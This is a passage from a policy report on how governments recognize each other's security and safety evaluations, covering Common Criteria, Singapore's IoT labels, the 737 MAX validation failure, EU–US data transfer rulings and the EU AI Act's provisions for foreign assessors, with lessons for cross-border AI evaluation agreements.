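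A regional scheme can also disrupt a wider one. A 2023 draft of the EUCC regulation would have told member states to end their participation in the CCRA in the areas the EUCC covered. Eurosmart (2023) marked the passage as a critical issue because it left no transition period in which national schemes and the EUCC could both issue certificates. Eurosmart (2024) still called international recognition "a significant uncertainty" and asked member states to uphold the CCRA until the EUCC had an equivalent agreement with other countries. Combitech's terms now mention applications for the CCRA, which suggests that there is a route between the two systems. A European agreement on AI evaluations could create the same problem for any member state that already had its own arrangement with the United States or Britain.

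### Singapore's labels for connected devices

Few makers of baby monitors or smart light bulbs would pay for a Common Criteria evaluation. Several governments instead offer a simpler label, which tells shoppers that a connected device meets certain security requirements. Singapore, which also develops tools for testing AI, has one of the most detailed schemes. It has four levels, which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024) describes:

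- Level 1 covers three basics: unique default passwords, a way to report vulnerabilities, and software updates.
- Level 2 covers all the mandatory requirements of ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices.
- Level 3 adds secure design principles during development, and an approved laboratory's analysis of the device's software.
- Level 4 adds structured penetration tests, in which an approved laboratory tries to break into the device.

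The label is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need at least Level 1 for sale in Singapore. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had labelled more than 800 products by October 2025, up from more than 500 a year earlier, according to its *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*. The totals don't separate products that qualified through a foreign label, so they are little help in judging how much manufacturers use the recognition agreements.

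Singapore signed its first agreement in 2021, with Finland. It then signed agreements with Germany in 2022, South Korea in 2024, and later the United Kingdom and Japan. The levels below come from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*.

| Foreign label or rule | Singapore level | What a product would still need for Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| German IT Security Label | Level 2 | Secure design, software analysis and penetration tests |
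| Finnish Cybersecurity Label, until August 2025 | Level 3 | Penetration tests |
| South Korean certificate, Basic or Standard | Level 3 | Penetration tests |
| Japanese STAR-1 label | Level 1, after a simplified application | The rest of the European standard, secure design and both kinds of laboratory test |
| Compliance with the UK's device security law | Level 1, after a simplified application | The rest of the European standard, secure design and both kinds of laboratory test |

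For example, a home security camera may have the German label, which rests mainly on the manufacturer's own declaration that the camera meets the requirements. BSI checks this declaration for plausibility. The manufacturer still has to apply for Singapore's label, using a special form that GoBusiness' *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT through Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* provides. Singapore then treats the camera as meeting Level 2, so the manufacturer does not have to show again that the camera follows the European standard.

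For Level 3, the manufacturer would have to show that it followed secure design principles and have an approved laboratory analyze the camera's software. Level 4 would also require penetration tests. The agreement maps the German label to Level 2 regardless of other evidence, so the label would give the manufacturer no credit for any penetration tests it had already commissioned in Germany.

The mapping loses information in the other direction too. Singaporean cameras at Level 2 and Level 4 both meet the requirements for the German label, so German shoppers who look only at that label can't tell which camera a laboratory has tried to break into. The mapping also loses information at the top of the South Korean scheme. The South Korean certificate has three grades, Lite, Basic and Standard, and a product with the highest grade still enters Singapore at Level 3.

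These mappings are cautious because the accepting side credits only tests that the other side's label requires, but they may discourage extra testing. A manufacturer that sells mainly through recognized labels has little reason to pay for penetration tests that get no credit abroad.

The agreement with Japan handles gaps more precisely. The two governments accept that their schemes are not directly equivalent and have identified where each falls short of the other. In Singapore, a product with the Japanese label needs extra evidence on one Level 1 provision about cryptography for software updates, and home gateways need further evidence. A product going from Singapore to Japan needs extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements. The manufacturer repeats only the part of the assessment that the first scheme did not cover. This takes more preparation than a simple mapping, because officials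 must compare the schemes line by line, and again whenever either changes.

The British agreement is looser toward Singapore's products. Any Singapore label, including Level 1, counts as compliance with the UK's compulsory device security law. A manufacturer could use a camera's German label to obtain a Singapore label, then use that one in Britain. Unless the agreement excludes labels obtained through recognition, Britain would in effect be relying on a German check. The third-country clause in the 1998 EU–US agreement guarded against this.

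The Finnish agreement ended on 1 August 2025, after Finland decided to close its labelling scheme. Singapore's rules had not changed, but manufacturers that had relied on the Finnish route had to find another one.

### EU and US device rules in late 2026

Voluntary labels will matter less in Europe as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. The act sets compulsory security requirements for most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Most of the act's other duties begin only in December 2027 (Heaton, *The EU clock that starts on Friday*, 2026).

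Singapore's agreement with Germany covers a German label, so it cannot exempt a camera from these duties, which come from EU law. Only the EU could grant recognition, and Article 34 of the act allows it to sign mutual recognition agreements with other countries. According to an explanatory recital reproduced in Springlex's *Article 34 Mutual recognition agreements* (2024), such agreements suit countries with comparable technical development and a compatible approach to conformity assessment. They would work like the 1998 agreement.

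Deep certificates may also have a role under the act. A draft standard for secure chips, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18330*, relies on evaluation under the EUCC, but the legal basis of the EUCC is being revised. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) reported in December that member states had dropped a proposal to let the EU label whole countries as security risks.

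The United States has made less progress. Its voluntary label for connected devices, the Cyber Trust Mark, dates from July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the framework in March 2024. The FCC paused the program in June 2025 over ties to China at UL Solutions, the testing company that was to lead it. UL Solutions stepped down that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). The FCC chose the ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator in April 2026.

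In October 2026 the FCC put Commissioner Olivia Trusty in charge of its Cyber Trust Mark program and asked for public comment. Trusty hopes to see labels on products in 2027. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), notes that the security controls and the methods for testing them still need to be settled. Geller reported in November, in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (2026), that the FCC was also seeking views on how to renew certificates and monitor products after sale. Other governments cannot compare the program with their own schemes until the FCC settles the tests.

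The dispute over UL Solutions was about the company's ties to China and its testing sites there. A government may reject a capable evaluator because it distrusts the evaluator's partners or location. Governments would probably be stricter about this with AI evaluators, who may handle unreleased models.

In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), issued that August, the EU and the United States promised to recognize more of each other's cybersecurity testing. The EU reaffirmed that American bodies can use the telecommunications annex of the 1998 agreement to become notified bodies for all the essential requirements of EU radio equipment law, including those on cybersecurity. The two sides also committed to negotiate a new mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity.

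The tariff part of the deal moved ahead first, with the EU formally adopting its measures in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). That same month, *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), from the European technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, was still urging both sides to launch a work programme for the cybersecurity agreement. It proposed starting with test results for a few clearly defined types of product, using the radio equipment route as a trial. The association has an interest in recognition, which would save its members money, but its proposal is narrow. It would leave both sides' rules in place and postpone other areas until someone can demonstrate equivalence.

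A broader group is working on labels. In November 2026 the European Commission joined the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative along with eleven countries, including Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants plan a forum for cooperation that respects each member's legal framework, according to the European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026). They have not agreed to recognize one another's labels through it. The United States is not on the Commission's list of participants.

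### Membership, cost or the quality of tests

Recognition is shallower under the CCRA than it was under SOG-IS, but the CCRA's larger membership does little to explain the difference. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that large groups can agree only on weak tests, or that recognition generally lowers standards, as some people fear.

The CCRA, with members on several continents, recognized level 4 for 14 years. The EUCC extended deep recognition to 27 countries, more than three times the number that first signed the 2010 SOG-IS agreement. Small groups have also chosen light tests. In March 2022 France and Germany agreed to accept each other's "fixed-time" certificates, for which evaluators have a limited number of days to examine a product (ANSSI, *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates*, 2022). The two governments also accept each other's deepest smart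 card evaluations, so a lack of trust cannot explain the lighter tests.

Cost explains why many vendors choose a light evaluation. The maker of a passport chip can spread the expense over millions of documents that last ten years. Network software changes much faster, and a long evaluation might finish after customers have moved to the next version. But cost doesn't directly explain why governments would stop recognizing deep evaluations, because recognition abroad saves money once a vendor has paid for level 4. Cost may have had an indirect effect, since buyers may start to demand level 4 if governments recognize it, and every vendor then faces the higher cost.

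The evidence best fits the explanation that the depth of recognition depends on the quality and comparability of tests. Within SOG-IS, the same governments recognized certificates up to level 4 for most products, but up to level 7 in two domains with shared attack methods. Singapore's agreements are all between two governments, but they also vary in depth, from Level 1 to Level 3, depending on what the partner's label requires.

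This evidence doesn't fully separate the effects of quality from those of cost. Smart card companies could afford to help develop shared attack methods because their customers would pay for deep testing. Evaluators could also compare techniques more easily because there were few specialized laboratories. Other industries might have developed equally good methods if their customers had wanted them.

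A frontier AI model changes as quickly as network software, so an expensive certificate could soon be out of date. But a serious failure could do far more harm than a faulty network switch, which is a reason to evaluate models as thoroughly as passport chips. Governments could already recognize each other's results on fixed tests, such as a set of virology problems with an agreed scoring method. Before recognizing deeper evaluations, in which experts try to defeat a model's safeguards, governments would need a common way to rate the attacks, as SOG-IS had for smart cards.

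They could also handle gaps between their rules the way Singapore and Japan do. The AI Office could accept a Californian evaluation of the risks that both sides' rules cover, and ask for separate evidence only on risks that only the EU's rules cover, such as harmful manipulation.

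## Recognition that broke down: the Boeing 737 MAX and EU–US data transfers

The electrical annex of 1998 failed before anyone could use it, but two other arrangements between Europe and the United States failed after years of daily use. In March 2019, European authorities stopped relying on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down decisions that had let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States.

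### How aviation authorities validate each other's certificates

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft design, a government must approve it by issuing a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for American aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then issues its own certificate, but leaves much of the checking to the FAA. Regulators call this validation, and the FAA does the same for European aircraft.

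The current rules, FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, require each authority to give the other's certification the same validity as its own. The FAA first classifies each American project. If the project is "basic", EASA does no technical work and issues its approval based on the FAA's statement that the design meets European requirements. For a design change, it does this within 15 working days. New airliner types are never classified as basic, nor are changes that involve new technology, a novel use of existing technology, or a subject on EASA's public list of safety concerns.

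For non-basic projects, EASA studies the design and writes a work plan. The plan may cover only the features that triggered EASA's review, and its engineers need a stated reason and a manager's approval to examine a test report. The FAA checks everything else against European requirements, as American laboratories do under the 1998 agreement. It then confirms in writing that the aircraft complies.

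EASA must follow the FAA's classification even when it has doubts, and can pursue them only in a later audit. The audit should not lead to a certificate being reopened unless it reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules. Both authorities also record the hours they spend on validation, with the stated aim of reducing their involvement.

### What EASA relied on for the 737 MAX

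The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Boeing applied to both authorities in June 2012, and both approved the first model in March 2017, under a 2015 version of the procedures. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency's team concentrated on the main new features it knew of, new compliance problems, and differences between American and European rules. The team looked closely at areas including the new engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled wing spoilers.

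EASA knew much less about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The MAX needed MCAS to comply fully with rules on how an aircraft handles near a stall, when the wings lose lift. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. EASA wrote that nobody had adequately presented MCAS to it as new or critical.

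Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as a "major" failure, rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which allowed it to do a less rigorous analysis. The FAA was poorly placed to correct this because it lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. The current transatlantic procedures explicitly recognize this delegation.

In 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reviewed how the FAA had certified the MAX's flight controls. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found the FAA had too little involvement in MCAS, and knew too little about it, to assess Boeing's certification plans properly. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did the delegated work. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new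 design. EASA was therefore relying on an FAA finding that rested heavily on Boeing's own work, and it could not tell from the FAA's signature alone how much FAA engineers had checked.

Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee were harsher. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), they blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, took no position on whether delegation was desirable in general. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), it recommended better communication between manufacturer and regulator. It also asked whether poor communication had hidden the consequences of a late change to MCAS, which began as a relatively benign system and became much more aggressive.

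A gap in the rules, as well as delegation, helps explain the failure. A manufacturer updating an approved design can often keep older standards for parts that the update does not affect. The panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this rule, but that the rule did not adequately address how changes add up and interact. European law took a similar approach, so a full European check might also have missed the problem.

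Problems also remained in areas that EASA had examined itself. During the original validation, it had looked at wiring rules and at how pilots handle unreliable airspeed readings. Its later review found a wiring hazard that those rules should have eliminated, and confirmed that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do.

### Two crashes and Europe's own review

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with faulty nose-down commands, and EASA adopted the order the same day. EASA was then relying on the FAA's judgment about the remedy as well as the design. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157. One of its sensors had shown an angle of 74.5 degrees and the other 15.3.

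This time other governments acted before the FAA. China grounded the MAX on 11 March. EASA followed on 12 March, with a ban that also covered foreign airlines flying into, within or out of the EU. Canada and the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return, listed in AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. Investigators had to understand the accidents well enough, EASA had to approve the design changes and make them compulsory, EASA had to complete its own wider review, and crews had to be adequately trained.

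The work took more than 20 months. EASA audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, and ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. For one type of failure it relied partly on other authorities' tests, because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

After the review, EASA concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots got results that differed from those in Boeing's documents. Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures affected certain high-precision approaches, so EASA prohibited MAX crews from flying them. EASA also raised the lowest height at which pilots could use the autopilot, after finding that Boeing had not justified its assumption that pilots would notice a fault within half a second.

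EASA cleared the modified aircraft on 27 January 2021, with new software, rewiring, revised manuals and compulsory training. It had also secured Boeing's commitment to build a more reliable angle sensing system into the larger MAX 10 and add it to existing aircraft. The FAA did not certify the MAX 10 until October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that existing MAX aircraft must have the improvements by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

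### Joint certification since the crashes

Before the crashes, the FAA and EASA had been moving toward checking less of each other's work. In September 2017, six months after approving the MAX, they agreed to accept each other's repair designs automatically and removed the last limits on accepting approvals of certain equipment, according to Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017). In January 2021, EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the transatlantic agreement had progressively reduced EASA's involvement in American projects. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Ky promised EASA would now take a more independent role.

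The written procedures have changed less than this promise suggests. EASA has added system safety requirements to the list of subjects that trigger its own review of large American aircraft, and in 2022 the FAA added human factors to its matching list. The international panel had found weaknesses in both areas. But EASA still learns about novel features mainly from the application. If Boeing and the FAA again failed to recognize a system as novel, EASA might again overlook it.

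Congress made a larger change to the American system with a 2020 law that added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how pilots interact with an aircraft. The MAX 10 is the first airliner the FAA has certified under all of these requirements. The law also helps Europe, because the quality of the American work limits the quality of the EASA validation that relies on it.

### "Essentially equivalent" protection for personal data

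EU law generally prohibits companies from sending personal data outside the EU unless the data remains suitably protected. The European Commission can lift this restriction for a country by issuing an adequacy decision, which is a type of equivalence decision. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but need not be identical. California's test for federal incident rules has similar wording.

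The EU's arrangements with the United States have covered only American companies that publicly promise to follow a set of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against a company that breaks its promise, but it can't restrain American intelligence agencies.

Suppose an Irish firm stores its customers' messages with an American cloud provider. The provider could keep every promise and still have to give the messages to an intelligence agency under American law. Under the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, an Irish customer had no adequate way to challenge this in court. Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbor, added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to hear complaints, but the ombudsperson could not bind the agencies.

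The European Court of Justice struck down both arrangements in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found that American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

| Arrangement | Commission decision | Remedy against US surveillance | Outcome |
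|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000 | No adequate remedy | Struck down in 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | 2016 | Ombudsperson without binding powers | Struck down in 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 | Data Protection Review Court | In force; appeal pending in November 2026 |

### The 2023 framework in court

For the third arrangement, President Biden issued an executive order that limited surveillance and led to the Data Protection Review Court, a Justice Department body that hears complaints from Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, arguing that the review court was not independent and that safeguards on bulk data collection were too weak.

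The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected the whole case on 3 September 2025. It held that agencies do not need permission before collecting data in bulk, as long as a court can review the collection afterwards. Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes that the judges found the Data Protection Review Court provides this review. The judges also relied on the limits in the executive order and on oversight by inspectors general and congressional committees, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*.

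The judgment gives the framework only limited security. A commentary in Lawfare suggested that the outcome may reflect weak arguments by Latombe more than the framework's strength. The General Court also noted that the Commission could suspend, amend or repeal its decision if American law changed after 2023. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

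American law changed on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling ended the FTC's independence, which EU treaty law requires of a data protection authority. By noyb's count, the Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asked the Commission in July to review the framework.

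Officials on both sides have defended the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department, who sees no practical effect on the FTC's power to enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The Commission's assessment was still under way in November, when more than 3,700 organizations were using the framework.

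Klingvall's distinction is sound, because the FTC does not supervise intelligence agencies. But the body that reviews surveillance complaints is also vulnerable, because it depends on an executive order that a president can change. Schrems' group goes too far in saying that the framework has already collapsed. It remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice strikes it down.

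### Why the two failures need different remedies

American and European aviation rules were similar enough for each side to rely on the other, and the main weakness was in how the FAA applied its own. More FAA specialists, less pressure on Boeing's delegated staff and a fuller account of MCAS could have improved the finding that EASA accepted. In the data cases, better compliance by companies would not have helped, because only the American government could give their customers a right to sue an intelligence agency.

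AI agreements could fail in either way. An American evaluator might test a model badly, as the FAA did with MCAS. Or a developer might promise European officials access to an unreleased model, and the American government might then block it. The reported White House request to withhold new models from British testers shows that the second is realistic.

Supporters of aviation recognition can point to a long safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The United States had recorded only one airline passenger death in more than ten years. These figures make it hard to argue that sharing certification work is inherently unsafe, but they do not isolate the effect of recognition, because better engines, training and air traffic control also prevent crashes.

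Supporters can also argue that withdrawing recognition worked as a safeguard. EASA grounded the 737 MAX two days after the second crash, without waiting for the FAA, and its own review led to limits that the original approval had lacked. It could also ground one family of aircraft while the wider agreement continued. But the grounding came more than four months after the first crash, too late to prevent the second.

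Withdrawal was much slower for data transfers. Safe Harbor lasted 15 years before a court ended it. The Commission had negotiated and approved the arrangement, and withdrawing it would have disrupted trade. Companies have other legal ways to send data abroad, such as standard contractual clauses, so the end of an adequacy decision need not stop every transfer.

For AI, the usefulness of withdrawing recognition depends partly on how a developer releases its model. A government can order a company to stop offering a model that runs on the company's own servers, much as EASA grounded the MAX. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, no government can recall every copy. Recognizing another jurisdiction's tests of downloadable models therefore requires stronger checks before release.

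### What an AI agreement would need

The accepting government needs a right to reopen a finding before anyone is harmed. Aviation audits normally require an unsafe condition. An AI agreement could set a lower bar, such as a credible new test showing that a model can solve virology problems it failed in the accepted evaluation. A finding should also apply only to a particular version of a model and its safeguards. MCAS became more dangerous when Boeing changed it during development, and AI developers can change a model's behavior after the evaluation.

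Reopening a finding requires access to the evidence behind it. EASA discovered errors in Boeing's documents by running simulations itself, which it could not have done with only a certificate from the FAA. An AI authority would need the test questions, the model's answers, the evaluator's methods and a record of which safeguards were active. It should also be able to repeat some tests. Sensitive material could stay in a secure facility, but if the foreign government refused all access, the accepting authority would have to take that government's word for the finding. Access matters even more where a finding rests on a company's self-assessment.

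Both sides should also have to report changes to their own systems. The aviation procedures cover changes to legal duties, staff, standards and delegated work, and either authority can then ask for a meeting. The dispute over the FTC suggests that notice alone is not enough. The Supreme Court's ruling in June 2026 was public, yet the Commission was still assessing it almost five months later. An agreement could set a deadline for deciding whether recognition should continue, and suspend recognition if the accepting government misses it. If Illinois repealed its audit requirement, for instance, New York would have to decide by the deadline whether to keep accepting findings from Illinois.

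Finally, someone who did not negotiate the agreement should be able to review it. The FAA invited foreign regulators to examine its work on the MAX only after both crashes. European courts can review an adequacy decision without a disaster, but they usually depend on someone like Schrems to bring a case. People at risk from an AI model may never learn that their government relied on a poor foreign test, so they may not know to challenge it. Regular reviews by an independent panel, with access to the test evidence and the power to recommend suspension, would not depend on their complaints.

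## Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a clause that would let foreign organizations assess AI products for the European market. They would check products against European rules, as under the 1998 EU–US agreement. However, the clause has no effect until the EU signs an agreement with their country, and it covers only AI systems with certain uses, such as face recognition. Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act, which lets the AI Office consider foreign evidence without a treaty.

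### What Article 39 requires

Under the EU AI Act, a conformity assessment body established under the law of a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body (European Commission, *Article 39*). It must meet the Act's requirements for European notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". Those requirements, in Article 31, include independence from the companies it assesses, competent staff and protection of confidential information.

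This equivalence covers the assessor but not the rules it applies. A foreign testing company can avoid Article 39 by setting up a subsidiary in a member state and applying there to become an ordinary notified body.

Article 39 refers only to "an agreement", and the EU already has recognition agreements with several countries. But the European Commission's *Recital 127* page, which gives the Act's explanation of the clause, refers to an agreement "to that extent", meaning one on accepting assessments under the Act. On this reading, the 1998 treaty would need a new annex before American bodies could assess AI systems. The recital also asks the Commission to pursue such agreements actively. Recitals guide courts but do not create duties themselves.

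The recital cites the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under that agreement, governments should accept foreign conformity assessments whenever possible, even if the procedures differ from their own. But each government can first check that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance and the foreign body is competent. The agreement encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition but doesn't require them to reach a deal. It also covers goods, so it is unclear whether it applies to an AI model that customers use over the internet, which looks more like a service.

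As of early December 2026, there appears to be no agreement under Article 39 and no announced negotiation for one. Switzerland may be the most natural first partner, because its assessment bodies already check many products for the EU market. According to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence an update*, the existing EU–Swiss agreement does not cover the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A Swiss manufacturer will therefore have to meet those duties separately, even if its product has passed an assessment in Switzerland.

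The EU and Switzerland signed an update to that agreement on 2 March 2026. MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) describes it as covering twenty product sectors, and both sides still have to ratify it. Recognising AI Act assessments would be a further step, and *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, by the law firm CMS, lists it among the additional measures Switzerland could take.

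The EU's recent AI diplomacy has had other aims. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Politico report that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The EU has also backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could share information about dangerous models, but doing so would not authorize a foreign laboratory to certify products for Europe.

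### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk either because of its use or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Annex III lists these uses under eight areas. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides whether someone can get a loan.

Providers assess most of these listed uses themselves. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software checks its own system against the Act without a notified body, so there is no work for a foreign assessor. The table combines the procedures in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

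| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Possible role for a foreign body under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as CV sorting | The provider | None |
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies harmonized standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Only if the provider wants an outside assessment |
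| Biometrics, where standards and specifications are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body | Yes |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where the Act requires outside assessment | A public market surveillance authority | None |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | Yes |
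| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires | None under Article 39 |

Biometric systems here are those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by physical traits, or infer their emotions. The Commission can later require outside assessment for the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. A shortage of European assessors could be an argument for accepting foreign ones.

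The Omnibus made the product category smaller. Machinery now follows its own law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law that apply by August 2028. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. AI also isn't high-risk merely because its product needs outside assessment for radio interference, if there is no risk to health or safety. This change matters for transatlantic recognition because radio equipment is one of the few areas in which American bodies already do the work of European notified bodies.

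Some systems from frontier developers could still need a notified body. If OpenAI sold an emotion recognition product that was built on its own model and needed outside assessment, the AI Office would be responsible for the assessment, and the Commission would have to entrust the work to a notified body at OpenAI's expense. The Commission could withdraw the task immediately if the body did it badly. The provision refers to bodies designated under the Act and does not mention foreign ones, so it is unclear whether a foreign body could do the work. Either way, the assessor would examine how well the product met the rules for emotion recognition, not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

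Notified bodies must use a new list of codes to specify the kinds of work they are applying to do. Some codes identify the product law or the type of biometric system. Others identify the technology, with separate codes for image processing, generative AI, and emerging types such as AI agents. An agreement with Japan, for example, could use these codes to accept a Japanese laboratory's work on image recognition but not on agents. Governments could then start with the technologies that assessors understand best.

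### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The rules on notified bodies, including Article 39, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties that would give these bodies work, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It blamed delays in writing standards and in setting up national authorities.

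Demand for assessors may also grow slowly after those dates. If a model of AI system was already on the market, providers can keep selling it without a new certificate until they significantly change its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Meanwhile, existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products if national authorities have checked certain aspects of the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

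Harmonized standards affect how much outside assessment the Act requires. A provider of a biometric system that follows standards covering all the technical requirements can avoid assessment by a notified body, in addition to gaining the usual presumption of conformity with the law.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes their first standard for the Act, which sets out a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated a week later, reports that the other standards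 were still in development.

One of these is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists the attacks the draft addresses, such as corrupting a system's training data or altering an image so that the system misreads it. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went out for comment in May 2026, with publication forecast for January 2027. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, specifies that the draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. The draft therefore mostly excludes protecting a data center from an ordinary break-in, which is a large part of protecting model weights.

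The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers that requirement. The EU and the United States have promised to negotiate an agreement on product cybersecurity, which could therefore help some AI providers meet this requirement. They would still need to show that they meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight.

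The unfinished standards make foreign assessors more useful but harder to trust. If the technical standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not adopted specifications to replace them, every new biometric system will need an outside assessment. European notified bodies may have more work than they can handle. But without agreed tests, foreign and European bodies could reach different conclusions about the same system. Governments addressed this problem in Common Criteria with joint profiles.

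### Why an ISO 42001 certificate is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. Certifiers in many countries can audit a company against it, but a certificate does not replace a recognition treaty. The standard is not among the harmonized European standards for the Act, so certification creates no presumption of conformity. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

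ISO 42001 and Article 17 of the Act differ partly in purpose. ISO 42001 requires an organization to set its own AI policy and objectives, assess its risks and keep improving its processes. Article 17 requires a quality management system built around particular legal duties. The provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing during and after development, a system for monitoring products after sale, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to European authorities. A company that had never sold in Europe could legitimately hold an ISO 42001 certificate without having that reporting procedure.

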